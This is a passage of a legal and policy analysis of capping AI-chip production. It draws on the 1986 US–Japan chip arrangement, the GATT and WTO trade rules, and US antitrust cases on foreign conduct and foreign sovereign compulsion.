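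A federal court later had to decide what happens when an international body changes the details of a limit. The case concerned methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. The treaty required wealthy countries to stop producing it by 2005, but its members could approve exceptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the EPA had allowed more of the gas than the members' decisions permitted.

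The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The appeals court held that decisions made after the United States ratified the treaty were international political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Treating them as law would have raised the question of whether Congress could give an international body lawmaking power.

The same problem could affect an AI treaty that let a council set a new production limit each year. The limit might bind the United States under international law, but it would not bind American producers until a domestic regulator adopted it and issued their quotas. If the regulator had not acted by 1 January, a company that followed the council's limit would be doing so voluntarily.

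Congress can also limit output before a treaty requires it to. It passed the HFC statute in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. American chemical companies already had allowances when the treaty's obligations began. A chip statute could take effect before an AI treaty, although producers elsewhere could expand output until their own governments joined the treaty.

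#### The International Energy Program

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974, the United States and other oil-importing countries created the International Energy Program, which required competing oil companies to work together. If the group lost at least 7 percent of its normal oil supply, members would reduce demand, draw on their stocks and share the available oil. Oil companies would have to tell officials, and sometimes each other, where their tankers were going and which shipments they could redirect. Rivals that exchanged this information and divided up deliveries in an ordinary market would face serious antitrust risk.

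The United States joined the programme through an executive agreement, so oil companies had even less reason to rely on the international text alone. Congress gave them an antitrust defence in section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, now 42 U.S.C. § 6272. The section's procedures are the only way to get antitrust protection for agreements that carry out the programme's emergency provisions, even when an energy minister makes an urgent request.

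Under OpenJurist's *42 USC 6272*, the Secretary of Energy writes the procedures and the Attorney General must approve them, after both consult the FTC and the Secretary of State. The State Department is consulted because the companies are helping to carry out an international commitment. The antitrust agencies can object if a plan goes further than the emergency requires.

As under the Defense Production Act, an oil company claiming the defence must show that it followed the rules and that its conduct fell within an approved plan. It loses the defence if the plaintiff proves that it acted to injure competition. Congress widened the covered activities in 1998, after the programme's members had come to rely more on coordinated releases of oil stocks than on dividing up cargoes. Until then, companies could not assume that the defence, which was written for sharing oil, also covered stock releases.

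Section 252 is the best existing model for a treaty that requires chipmakers to coordinate. If governments agreed to limit HBM but could not decide which factories should close first, the producers might have to compare their capacity and maintenance schedules. A statute like section 252 could protect those discussions while leaving prices outside the approved plan, but it would protect the companies only in the United States. The oil companies also needed an exemption from European competition law, which the European Commission granted in 1983.

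## The 1986 US–Japan chip arrangement

In early 1987 Japan's trade ministry pressed the country's chipmakers to cut production, eventually to about a third below its level at the end of 1986. The United States had asked Japan to stop its companies from selling memory chips below cost, not to limit production, but Japanese officials had few ways to raise prices except by reducing supply. This episode is the closest historical case to governments steering the output of advanced chips.

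Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) used forecasts and requests, not legal orders, to get companies to limit chip output. The companies that complied had no antitrust exemption for doing so. In 1988, a GATT panel ruled that Japan had broken trade rules by restricting chip exports.

### The dumping cases

Dumping traditionally meant selling a product abroad for less than at home. By the 1980s, American law also covered sales below a "fair value" that officials calculated from production costs. *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* (Flamm 1993) gives this value for chips as roughly the average cost of production plus 8 percent for profit. If imports sold for less and harmed American producers, importers had to pay an extra duty.

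Chip demand slumped in 1985, and American companies filed complaints against Japanese rivals. In June, Micron accused four of them of dumping DRAM. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed in September with a complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on newer DRAM without a company complaint. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbied for American producers, separately accused Japan of keeping foreign chips out of its home market.

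In March 1986 the department announced preliminary dumping margins averaging about 40 percent for the newer DRAM. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) points out that this did not necessarily mean Japanese companies were losing money. The one company with verifiable profit figures for an older type of DRAM had earned more than the 8 percent that the law required.

Flamm gives two innocent reasons for selling below cost. Because chipmakers learn by producing, a company may accept a loss on a new chip to reduce its later costs. In a slump, it may also keep running a factory it has already paid for as long as prices cover the running costs. Flamm does not try to determine whether the Japanese companies were also trying to drive out their rivals.

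### What the two governments agreed

Japan and the United States signed the arrangement on 2 September 1986, and the United States suspended the remaining cases. The arrangement was to stay in force until 31 July 1991 (GATT, *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United*, 1986).

Under related agreements with the Commerce Department, Japanese companies reported their costs, and the department set a minimum American price for each company every quarter, which let efficient companies keep charging less. Under Flamm's approximation, a company with average costs of $2.00 a chip would have a minimum price of about $2.16, while a rival with costs of $2.50 would have to charge at least $2.70.

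American chipmakers feared that minimum prices in the United States alone would divert cheap Japanese chips to other countries where American firms also competed. Japan therefore agreed to monitor costs and export prices for those markets "as appropriate". It promised "appropriate actions" only against low-priced exports to the United States, but American officials expected it to stop dumping everywhere.

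The arrangement also called for "gradual and steady" improvement in foreign companies' access to the Japanese market, where their share was about 8.5 percent. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that the foreign share would rise to slightly above 20 percent within five years. The two governments later disagreed about whether this was a promise.

The arrangement did not limit production. The closest it came was a statement that both governments intended to avoid policies that encouraged "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

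The first minimum prices were so high that by late September the American price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip had almost doubled. Irwin blames the Commerce Department's use of old production data. *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement*, a 1987 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the Japanese companies had at first refused to provide cost data.

Buyers quickly looked for cheaper chips abroad. Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew chips from Asia to Canada or Mexico and then drove them into the United States illegally. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 was worth $50,000 a trip. An AI chip cap that raised prices in only some countries would create the same opportunity.

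### How MITI restrained output

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to make the arrangement work, but it had no legal power to order chipmakers to produce less. So it relied on "administrative guidance", informal and nonbinding requests that Japanese companies often followed.

MITI began publishing quarterly forecasts of chip supply and demand. It sent questionnaires to manufacturers and large users, then gave a draft to a committee that included both groups as well as academics and other experts. Officials told manufacturers that they expected production to follow the forecast closely, but did not set quotas for individual companies.

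In February 1987 MITI asked companies to cut first-quarter production to 23 percent below the level of the last quarter of 1986. In March it asked them to cut second-quarter production to 32 percent below the same baseline, about 12 percent below the first-quarter target. These figures come from a paper that Japan gave the United States in April 1987. Irwin puts the cut requested in February at 10 percent.

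MITI also had a more forceful tool in export licensing. Exporters already needed licences under Western controls on technology sales to communist countries, and in November 1986 the ministry began using the applications to check prices. In January 1987 it lowered the licensing threshold from ¥1 million per shipment to ¥50,000. Applications nearly doubled, and some took months to process. Japan maintained that it never refused a licence because of a low price, but exporters could not be sure why their applications were delayed.

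Many companies at first ignored or evaded the guidance. Each could profit by producing more while the others held back. Irwin reports that the Japanese subsidiary of the American company Texas Instruments was among the least cooperative. Brokers also bought chips in Japan, where the arrangement did not control prices, and resold them abroad.

American officials concluded that Japan was not complying with the arrangement. On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in other countries and the rest to the lack of progress in opening the Japanese market. The tariffs covered products made by the main chip producers, including NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, and Irwin thinks they led the companies to follow MITI's guidance more closely. By November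 the administration was satisfied that the dumping had stopped, and it had lifted all the tariffs related to it.

The American industry association complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages with the production cuts. Irwin finds this criticism baffling, because the association had asked for higher prices and buyers would purchase fewer chips at those prices. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official involved in the dispute, later called the result "a government-led cartel".

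### Prices and profits from 1987 to 1989

DRAM prices normally fall rapidly after a new type of chip comes out, but the price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, an increase of 59 percent.

Irwin attributes this mainly to rapidly growing demand from computer makers, but he thinks the cuts also contributed. By 1988 they had affected companies' decisions about building new capacity, so producers were less prepared when demand recovered. He does not quantify the two effects separately. In Tech Monitor, a defender of the arrangement complained that blaming it for everything that happened in the chip market had become popular.

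The Commerce Department also set minimum prices for EPROMs, but EPROM prices did not rise in the same way as DRAM prices. American companies had stayed in the EPROM market and Japanese producers had a much smaller share of it, so the Japanese producers had less power to restrict supply. This suggests that minimum prices alone did not cause the DRAM increase. The comparison does not rule out a larger role for demand, because the computer boom may have affected the two products differently.

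Japanese producers, the companies the agreement was supposed to discipline, benefited most from the high prices. Market analysts cited by Flamm put their 1988 profit on the next generation of DRAM at $1.2 billion. Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor guaranteed memory producers above-normal profits, and that Japanese companies made up about 90 percent of those producers.

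Texas Instruments and Micron also gained. Irwin, citing the economist Laura Tyson, reports that DRAM accounted for as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988 and that Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But the American companies that had left the DRAM market did not return. High prices instead helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai enter it from South Korea, which the arrangement did not cover. Hyundai's memory business later became Hynix. An AI chip cap that left out a country with capable manufacturers could likewise help those manufacturers replace the producers that complied.

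Computer buyers paid for these gains. Flamm estimated that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the cost of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. A rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, which Irwin cites, puts the loss to American consumers at $1.2 billion. Foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million, which together is less than consumers lost.

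The restraint may also have continued after MITI stopped directing it. In his 1996 book *Mismanaged Trade*, Flamm argues that the arrangement created a Japanese cartel, which MITI first guided and the companies later ran themselves. His evidence includes company costs, press reports, interviews and wide regional differences in chip prices. Hart finds the argument persuasive in *Flawed policy*, a review of the book.

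Irwin more cautiously refers to "indications" of a market-sharing cartel. From 1989 MITI was intervening less, yet American DRAM prices stayed well above estimates of the official minimums, so the minimums could not have been keeping prices that high. Strong demand could explain some of the difference. But the companies could also have learned from months of official meetings and forecasts how much restraint to expect from one another, even without an explicit agreement. A chip regulator would face the same risk if it ended quotas after several years and producers still knew one another's plans in detail.

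American computer companies organised against the price floors in 1989, and the two governments dropped the floors when they renewed the arrangement in 1991. They kept the target of a 20 percent foreign share of Japan's chip market, which foreign chipmakers reached in the last quarter of 1992.

### The GATT panel

The European Economic Community, a predecessor of the European Union, objected that the two leading chip-producing countries had agreed to raise prices for everyone else. It complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then the main treaty on world trade. *Japan* (1988), the GATT panel's report, largely upheld its complaint about exports.

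Article XI of the treaty forbids governments to restrict exports through quotas, licences "or other measures", except duties, taxes and other charges. Europe argued that MITI's guidance was one of these measures. It said that companies did not need a legal order if they knew the government would respond to non-cooperation by adopting stronger rules.

Japan replied that MITI only monitored prices and told companies when it was concerned, and that the companies had decided for themselves to stop dumping because cheap exports led other countries to impose duties. Japan added that its society was not so feudal that companies automatically obeyed official requests.

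Japan had given Washington a very different account of its conduct. In the April 1987 paper, it wrote that it had "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cutbacks" and tightened export licensing. Elsewhere in the paper, it called the cuts "recently-ordered".

The panel began with the wording of Article XI, which refers to measures and not only to laws or regulations. A restriction could therefore count whatever its legal status. But the panel did not think that every official request was a restriction, so it asked two questions:

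- Did companies have sufficient incentives or disincentives to follow the request?
- Did the restriction essentially depend on government action?

It answered yes to both. The companies knew by April 1987 that Japan had made a commitment to the United States and that breaking it would harm Japan. They also knew that MITI had enough data to identify anyone selling below cost. Exporters had to report their prices and could be fined or imprisoned for up to six months if they didn't, but there was no penalty for charging too little.

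The companies' earlier behaviour showed that the government's role was essential. MITI put less pressure on them until January 1987, and they kept producing and selling more than it wanted. Japan had told the panel that the system would collapse if companies pursued their own profits and ignored MITI. The panel concluded that MITI's system differed from formal export controls in "form rather than substance".

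Japan had also taken the opposite position in an earlier case about agricultural imports, arguing that guidance to farmers counted as a government measure if it was effective, even if it was not mandatory. The panel cited that case to support its ruling.

The GATT panel also found that delays of up to three months in issuing licences had restricted exports. It rejected Japan's argument that the restrictions were justified because they prevented dumping. The treaty lets importing countries impose duties on dumped goods, but it does not let exporting countries restrict exports to prevent dumping. Europe failed to prove that Japan had favoured American chips in the Japanese market.

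GATT's governing council adopted the report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But*). In March 1989, Japan said it would collect price information only after chips had been exported (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). Europe was not opposed to price floors in general, since it made its own agreement with Japan on minimum chip prices in 1989 (Irwin).

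### Export restraints under today's trade rules

Article XI still applies through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995. Governments also directly banned "voluntary export restraints", in which an exporting country agrees to sell less to protect producers elsewhere. Jean Monnet Program (2006), a set of teaching materials on trade law, notes that many earlier restraints were voluntary only in form.

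Article 11 of the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards bars governments from seeking, adopting or maintaining such a restraint, alone or with other countries. The ban also covers similar measures, and the agreement's examples include export-price monitoring that protects an industry, which closely matches what Japan did in 1986. Governments also may not encourage or support equivalent private restraints, so the United States could not avoid the ban by asking Samsung and SK hynix, rather than South Korea, to limit exports in order to protect Micron.

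A chip cap for safety would have a different purpose from the 1986 arrangement. If it limited Micron as strictly as its foreign rivals, a complaining country would find it harder to argue that the cap protected American industry. That argument would be stronger if the United States exempted its own factories or negotiated limits only for foreign ones.

Article XI would be a more likely basis for a complaint. A limit on total production does not by itself restrict exports, because a company can sell its allotted output at home or abroad. The 1988 panel did not decide whether production cuts alone violate the article. It held only that MITI's forecasts had made the ministry's restrictions on low-priced exports more effective. But South Korea exports much of the HBM it makes, so another country could argue that a Korean production cap was really an export limit. If officials also asked producers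 to supply domestic customers first, the panel's reasoning would support that argument even if the request was informal.

If a cap violated Article XI, governments could invoke several exceptions. Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. WTO judges weigh how much a measure contributes to its goal against how much it restricts trade, and ask whether a reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. Governments would have to explain why tracking AI chips or regulating data centres would not be enough. They would also need evidence that limiting chips reduces the danger, which would be hard to provide for a catastrophe that has not happened.

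They would then have to apply the cap fairly. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an import ban could be necessary to reduce health risks from waste tyres. Brazil still lost, partly because it had exempted its regional trading partners. A chip cap that exempted allies could fail for the same reason unless the exemptions served the safety goal.

Article XXI, the security exception, gives governments more freedom but covers only certain situations, such as an "emergency in international relations". In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, but it largely deferred to Russia on which measures were necessary. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of the exception to justify steel and aluminium tariffs. A serious international crisis over AI would probably qualify, but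 a general fear of future AI might not. The article also protects action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution requiring the cap would give it a much stronger legal basis.

The safest solution would be a waiver from WTO members, who can grant one by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. They approved one in 2003 for countries that restricted trade in diamonds used to finance wars. Countries that signed a chip treaty would have little reason to challenge it, but a country that stayed out and paid more for chips might, as Europe did with the US–Japan arrangement in 1987.

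### Why no antitrust case followed

There is no known American prosecution over the 1987 production cuts, nor any known private suit or formal Justice Department approval of them. Before the governments signed the arrangement, economists at the Justice Department and elsewhere in the administration feared that it would lead to a worldwide cartel, according to Irwin. The American industry association had asked for an investigation of antimonopoly violations, but its complaint was about access to the Japanese market.

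The arrangement gave producers no antitrust exemption, and each government was to carry it out under its existing laws. The Justice Department had given Japan more reassurance in 1981, when the attorney general wrote that carmakers following Japanese government limits on exports to the United States could be treated as acting under compulsion.

A prosecution in 1987 would have been awkward for the American government, which had demanded higher prices and imposed tariffs when Japanese companies did not raise them enough. Prosecutors would also have needed evidence from Japan that the companies had agreed among themselves, and each company could have said that it was responding separately to MITI. A company could also keep to its own minimum price, which the Commerce Department set, without any agreement with its rivals.

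Private buyers would have had a similar problem. In March 1986, the Supreme Court's decision in *Matsushita v. Zenith*, a case against Japanese television makers, had made it harder to infer a conspiracy from ambiguous evidence. Computer companies also depended on Japanese memory during the shortage, which may have made them reluctant to sue their suppliers. The companies successfully lobbied for a change in the arrangement instead.

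The companies' conduct may still have been unlawful. Japan told the GATT panel that manufacturers would have violated Japanese antitrust law if they had conspired over production volumes, and stressed that MITI had not assigned volumes to individual companies. If Flamm is right that the producers later ran the cartel themselves, official guidance would have been a weak defence for that period.

Japan's defence of its guidance before the trade panel would also have made it harder for its chipmakers to defend themselves in an American court. A chipmaker claiming that its government had compelled it to cut output would have had to explain why that government told the panel its requests were voluntary. The panel's ruling would have helped the chipmaker but would not have bound an American court. A government that wants to protect its producers from antitrust claims would do better to issue a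 written order with fixed quotas and justify it openly under trade law.

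## Foreign chipmakers and the reach of US law

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, and SK hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM in South Korea. If these companies agreed to limit output, the limits would apply mainly to factories abroad, but many of the customers who paid more would be American. US antitrust law would usually apply, although many of those customers could not use it to claim damages.

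The companies might have a defence if their own governments had ordered the limit. American courts have accepted that defence when a government required the conduct, but have rejected it when the government only permitted it.

### The test for foreign conduct

In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States and did. Congress had already narrowed the act's reach in 1982 with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA), so that American exporters could sell jointly abroad without breaking American law, as long as they harmed only foreign markets.

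The FTAIA removes most foreign trade from the Sherman Act but leaves imports into the United States fully covered. The Sherman Act applies to other foreign conduct only if both of these conditions are met:

- The conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic trade, on imports or on an exporter in the United States.
- That effect gives rise to a claim under the Sherman Act.

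If chipmakers agreed to ship fewer AI chips to Europe without reducing American supply, the Sherman Act would probably not apply, though European law would. A limit on their total output would also raise prices in the United States, so they could not expect to fall outside the Act.

### Foreign buyers

The second condition comes from a few words at the end of the statute, and courts have used it to reject claims by foreign customers. In the leading case, vitamin makers fixed prices around the world. Five distributors from Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in the United States, although they had bought their vitamins elsewhere. They argued that the cartel had also raised American prices, and that since an American buyer could have sued over this, they could too.

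In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (Breyer, 2004), the Supreme Court held that a buyer in the United States could sue over the higher American price, but a buyer in Ecuador could not sue over a separate price increase there. The opinion relied mainly on comity, the respect that countries show for one another's authority. Germany, Canada and Japan had objected that their citizens would use American courts to avoid their own countries' less generous remedies. They also feared that the prospect of treble-damages suits by buyers worldwide would discourage cartel members from confessing.

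Breyer had assumed that the foreign harm was independent of the American harm. When the case returned to the appeals court, the distributors argued that the two were connected. Vitamins are easy to ship, so if American prices had stayed low, traders could have bought vitamins there and undercut the cartel abroad. The court ruled in 2005 that this was not enough, because high American prices may have been necessary for the cartel to succeed elsewhere but did not directly cause the prices the distributors paid.

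A British computer manufacturer, Centerprise, made the same argument about the DRAM cartel. It wanted to represent everyone outside the United States who had bought directly from the DRAM makers between July 1999 and June 2002. Fisher and Noonan (2008) rejected the claim in *In re Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Antitrust Litigation*. Fisher, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that the conspiracy as a whole had raised prices in both countries, and that the American increase had not itself caused the British one. Centerprise had also tried to show that American and foreign prices moved together, but this correlation could not prove that one directly caused the other.

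Noonan agreed with the result but doubted that it had much to do with causation. "Location, not logic, keeps Centerprise's claim out of court," he wrote. Anyone fixing DRAM prices in the United States could have foreseen the harm to buyers abroad, he reasoned, but Congress and the Supreme Court had decided that protecting foreign consumers was normally the job of their own governments.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Validates a Theory of Extraterritorial Antitrust Regulation in Global Price-Fixing Case* describes the Ninth Circuit's standard as restrictive and discusses a later case in which the court accepted one theory for reaching foreign conduct. A German company that bought HBM in Germany from a cartel would usually have to seek damages in Europe. The cartel members would therefore owe treble damages on only part of their worldwide sales but face claims in several countries.

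### The display-panel cases

Memory chips usually reach American consumers inside other products, as do the flat display panels in laptops and monitors. From 2001 to 2006, six Taiwanese and South Korean panel makers held regular "Crystal Meetings" in Taiwan to agree on prices. Attendees staggered their arrivals and departures to avoid being seen together.

Verrilli, Baer and colleagues report in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that the cartel's meetings raised the companies' margins by an average of $53 a panel, on an average price of $205. If costs had been the same without the meetings, the panels would have sold for about $152, so the cartel raised prices by roughly 35 percent. The companies sold at least $71.8 billion worth of price-fixed panels worldwide. About $638 million worth went to the United States as loose panels, and another $23.5 billion worth arrived inside computers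 and monitors. Direct imports therefore made up less than 3 percent, by value, of the panels that reached the country.

#### The prosecution of AU Optronics

A California jury convicted the Taiwanese panel maker AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and two of its executives. The court fined the company $500 million and sentenced each executive to three years in prison, far more than the four to eight months that most of the DRAM executives served.

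The appeals court upheld the convictions on two grounds. In *United States v. Hui Hsiung*, McKeown (2014) held that selling loose panels to American customers was import trade, so the FTAIA did not apply to it, and that these sales alone could support the verdict. She also found that the panels assembled into products abroad affected American prices directly enough for US law to apply. Panels made up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a monitor and 30 to 40 percent of that of a notebook computer. American computer companies often negotiated the panel prices themselves, and one Dell factory in Malaysia sent everything it made to the United States.

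AU Optronics argued that an agreement made in Taiwan should at least be judged under the more lenient rule of reason. McKeown applied the per se rule because the agreement was ordinary price fixing and the companies had carried out part of it in the United States. She also let the trial judge base the fine on what the whole cartel had gained, without subtracting the fines that other members had paid. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Hsiung v. United States* (2015).

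Courts still disagree about how direct the effect must be. The Ninth Circuit requires an "immediate consequence" of the conduct, while two other appeals courts accept a reasonably close causal connection. *What Effects Are “Direct” Enough to Satisfy the FTAIA*, an analysis of the 2014 decisions, concludes that they left no clear rule for price-fixed components.

#### Motorola's claim for damages

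Motorola, which made mobile phones, sued the same panel makers for damages. The company itself had bought about 1 percent of the panels at issue, in the United States, and its foreign subsidiaries, mainly in China and Singapore, had bought the rest. The subsidiaries put 42 percent of all the panels into phones that Motorola then imported into the United States, and 57 percent into phones sold abroad.

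Motorola had a good claim only for the 1 percent. Posner (2014) rejected its other claims in *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*, an opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The 57 percent had never entered the United States. For the 42 percent, he was willing to assume a direct effect on American phone prices, but the subsidiaries had overpaid for the panels. They had paid abroad and could sue there. Motorola was only an indirect purchaser, so it could not recover damages under federal law.

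Motorola replied that it had set the price and quantity of every order from the United States. Posner thought that a company that set up foreign subsidiaries for its own benefit, including tax benefits, could not ignore them when it wanted treble damages. He also saw little evidence that Motorola had lost money. In his example, a cartel raises the price of a $10 panel to $12, and the price of the finished phone rises from $150 to $152, or only 1.33 percent. The court amended its opinion in January 2015 but kept the core of its reasoning, according to PYMNTS.

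The Justice Department could still bring a prosecution over the same sales. Posner explained that the FTAIA's first condition determines whether there is a violation, while the second determines who may sue over it. Prosecutors can also consult foreign governments before bringing a case, which private plaintiffs have little reason to do.

### From Taiwan to Texas

Suppose several chipmakers agree to limit output, without any government order, and the price of an AI chip rises from $10,000 to $15,600, as in the earlier example. One of them makes eight of these chips in Taiwan and sells them to an independent company in Mexico, which builds them into a server. A data-centre operator in Texas buys the server.

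The chips in that server now cost $124,800 instead of $80,000. If everything else in it costs $40,000 and the Mexican company passes on the exact increase, the Texas operator pays $164,800 instead of $120,000, or 37 percent more. That effect on American trade would be hard to call indirect or insubstantial. The chipmakers would know that many servers assembled in Mexico go to the United States.

| What happens to the chips | Could the Justice Department prosecute? | Who could claim federal damages? |
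|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker sells them directly to the Texas operator | Yes, as import trade | The Texas operator |
| The Mexican company buys them and sells the server in Texas | Probably, because of the effect on server prices | Probably nobody |
| The Mexican company buys them and sells the server in Mexico | Not on the basis of this sale | Nobody |

The second row is the example above, in which the Mexican company bought directly from the cartel but overpaid in Mexico. The Texas operator overpaid in the United States but bought indirectly. It could ask a federal court to stop the agreement, since the limit on indirect purchasers applies only to damages. Texas law would not help it much, because the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1995 that indirect purchasers cannot recover antitrust damages under state law either. An operator in California could sue under that state's more generous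 law.

A large American customer could strengthen its right to sue by buying the chips itself, taking delivery in the United States and then sending them to Mexico for assembly. It would pay for extra shipping and might lose tax advantages. If it bought the chips itself but took delivery in Taiwan or Mexico, its right to sue would be less certain. The ruling against Motorola does not bind federal courts in Texas or California, though they may find it persuasive.

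The FTAIA therefore protects chipmakers much better against private claims than against prosecution. For protection from both, a foreign producer would need to show that a government had made it limit output.

### When a foreign government gives the order

American courts use three overlapping doctrines in these cases. Foreign sovereign compulsion is the defence that a foreign government ordered the conduct that US law forbids. Under the act of state doctrine, courts will not declare a foreign government's official acts in its own territory invalid. Comity guides how judges interpret the FTAIA and can lead them to dismiss a case when American and foreign law conflict.

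The Supreme Court has never squarely adopted the compulsion defence. It avoided the question in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), even though Japan's government told the Court that it had required the television makers' export arrangements. Lower courts have had to develop the defence from a few cases.

#### Vanadium and Venezuelan oil

During the Second World War, Canada controlled supplies of vanadium, a metal used to strengthen steel. Officials made a Canadian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide the only agent allowed to buy it for Canadian industry. Continental Ore, a competing supplier, lost its Canadian business and alleged that the subsidiary had shut it out as part of a conspiracy.

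In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court refused to excuse the conduct of Union Carbide's Canadian subsidiary. Canada had given the subsidiary the power to choose suppliers, but no official had told it to stop buying from Continental Ore, and none was known to have approved a plan to monopolise the trade. The same reasoning would apply if South Korea let an association of HBM makers divide a national quota.

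In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies defeated an antitrust claim because Venezuela had left them no choice. Interamerican wanted Venezuelan crude oil to process in New Jersey, but Venezuelan officials forbade its suppliers to sell to it. Caleb Wright, a federal judge in Delaware, ruled that the suppliers had not violated the Sherman Act by obeying. He wrote that when a government compels a trade practice, "acts of business become effectively acts of the sovereign".

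Interamerican also argued that the order was invalid under Venezuelan law. Wright declined to examine that question, since a company facing an official order cannot realistically wait for a foreign court to decide whether the official had authority. But he noted there was no evidence that the suppliers had asked for the boycott or used powers delegated to them. Chipmakers that drafted their own quotas and asked a ministry to sign them would have a weaker defense.

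A foreign government's approval is not enough to protect companies from US antitrust law. In 1962 a federal judge in New York ruled against Swiss watchmakers whose agreements restricted watchmaking in the United States. The Swiss government had approved of the system, but Swiss law did not require the companies to make those agreements.

#### The 1981 letter on Japanese cars

In spring 1981, while Congress was considering import quotas, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the first year. Since a request from the Reagan administration would not have protected the carmakers from antitrust law, the two governments relied on a Japanese government order.

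Japan's trade ministry, MITI, would cap each carmaker's exports in a written directive and could require export licences if a company did not comply. On 7 May, Attorney General William French Smith told the Japanese ambassador that American antitrust law would not be violated if MITI divided the total among the companies and they complied. He said the companies could properly be viewed as acting under compulsion, and he thought American courts would probably agree.

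The letter was only an opinion and did not bind private plaintiffs. But it rested on facts that a court could check, because the government had set a number for each company. MITI's later guidance to DRAM makers, which included forecasts and general requests, was much weaker evidence of compulsion.

Chipmakers could ask for a similar letter before a cap began. The Justice Department would need the text of the foreign order, an explanation of how the total would be divided among producers, and the penalty for exceeding it. The letter would help the producers show that they had not invented the compulsion after being accused of running a cartel.

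#### The Chinese vitamin C case

In January 2005, American buyers sued several Chinese companies for fixing the price and limiting the supply of vitamin C exports. The companies did not deny coordinating but argued that China had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting them.

The ministry described a system in which exporters agreed on a minimum price at meetings of a chamber of commerce. Each export contract then needed the chamber's stamp, known as a "chop", and customs officers would stop shipments without one. If a company undercut the minimum, the chamber could refuse to stamp its contract.

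Other evidence suggested that the companies had a choice. China had told the WTO in 2002 that it no longer managed vitamin C exports, and the chamber had described the companies' agreement as voluntary and reached without government intervention. Trial judge Brian Cogan ruled in 2011 that Chinese law had not compelled the price fixing. In March 2013, after the other companies had settled, a Brooklyn jury found Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its parent liable. The jury set the loss at $54.1 million, which the court tripled to about $162 million. With the settlements subtracted, the two companies owed about $148 million.

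The Second Circuit threw out the verdict in 2016. It held that an American court must accept a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law when that government appears before the court. In June 2018, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a foreign government's account deserves "respectful consideration" but does not settle the question. Judges should consider how clear and well supported the account is, whether the government prepared it for the lawsuit, and whether it is consistent with the government's earlier statements.

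The companies still won in the Second Circuit, which reexamined the Chinese rules and held in August 2021, by two votes to one, that they had required the exporters to coordinate prices and output. Because the companies could not obey both Chinese law and the Sherman Act, the court concluded that comity favoured dismissal and that the United States could raise its objections through diplomacy or trade cases. Judge Richard Wesley dissented because he did not think Chinese law had required the price fixing. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

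The 2021 decision helps foreign chipmakers because the exporters won even though they had negotiated the minimum price themselves. China had ordered them to agree on a price but had not set it. If South Korea ordered SK hynix and Samsung to meet and divide an HBM quota, they could argue that American law should treat them the same way. A plaintiff could answer with the vanadium case, in which the Canadian government had also left the choice to a company. But Canada had not required its agent to exclude anyone, while the appeals court found that China had required its exporters to fix a price. Relying on that difference would be risky, because the exporters spent 16 years in court, lost before a jury, and persuaded only two of the three judges who made the final ruling.

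#### How specific the order must be

A foreign law that merely permits an output limit does not conflict with American law. In *Hartford Fire*, London reinsurers argued that British law allowed their conduct, but the Supreme Court found no conflict because they could have obeyed both countries' laws by not engaging in that conduct. To establish a conflict, a chipmaker needs to show that its own country's law prohibited it from producing more.

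Guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2017 set conditions for a defense of foreign government compulsion. The foreign government must have compelled the conduct with a threat of penal or other severe sanctions, and it must have acted as a government rather than as a trader. The agencies normally accept its formal statement that it would have punished a refusal, if the statement explains in detail how local law would have applied.

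If South Korea's industry ministry ordered SK hynix to make no more than 10 million HBM stacks in 2028 or lose its production licence, the company could show exactly what it had to do and the penalty for refusing. If the ministry instead asked both Korean producers to keep output "in line with demand", they would have to explain why that meant 10 million stacks and not 12 million. Even if they had been under informal pressure, they would have trouble proving it to an American jury.

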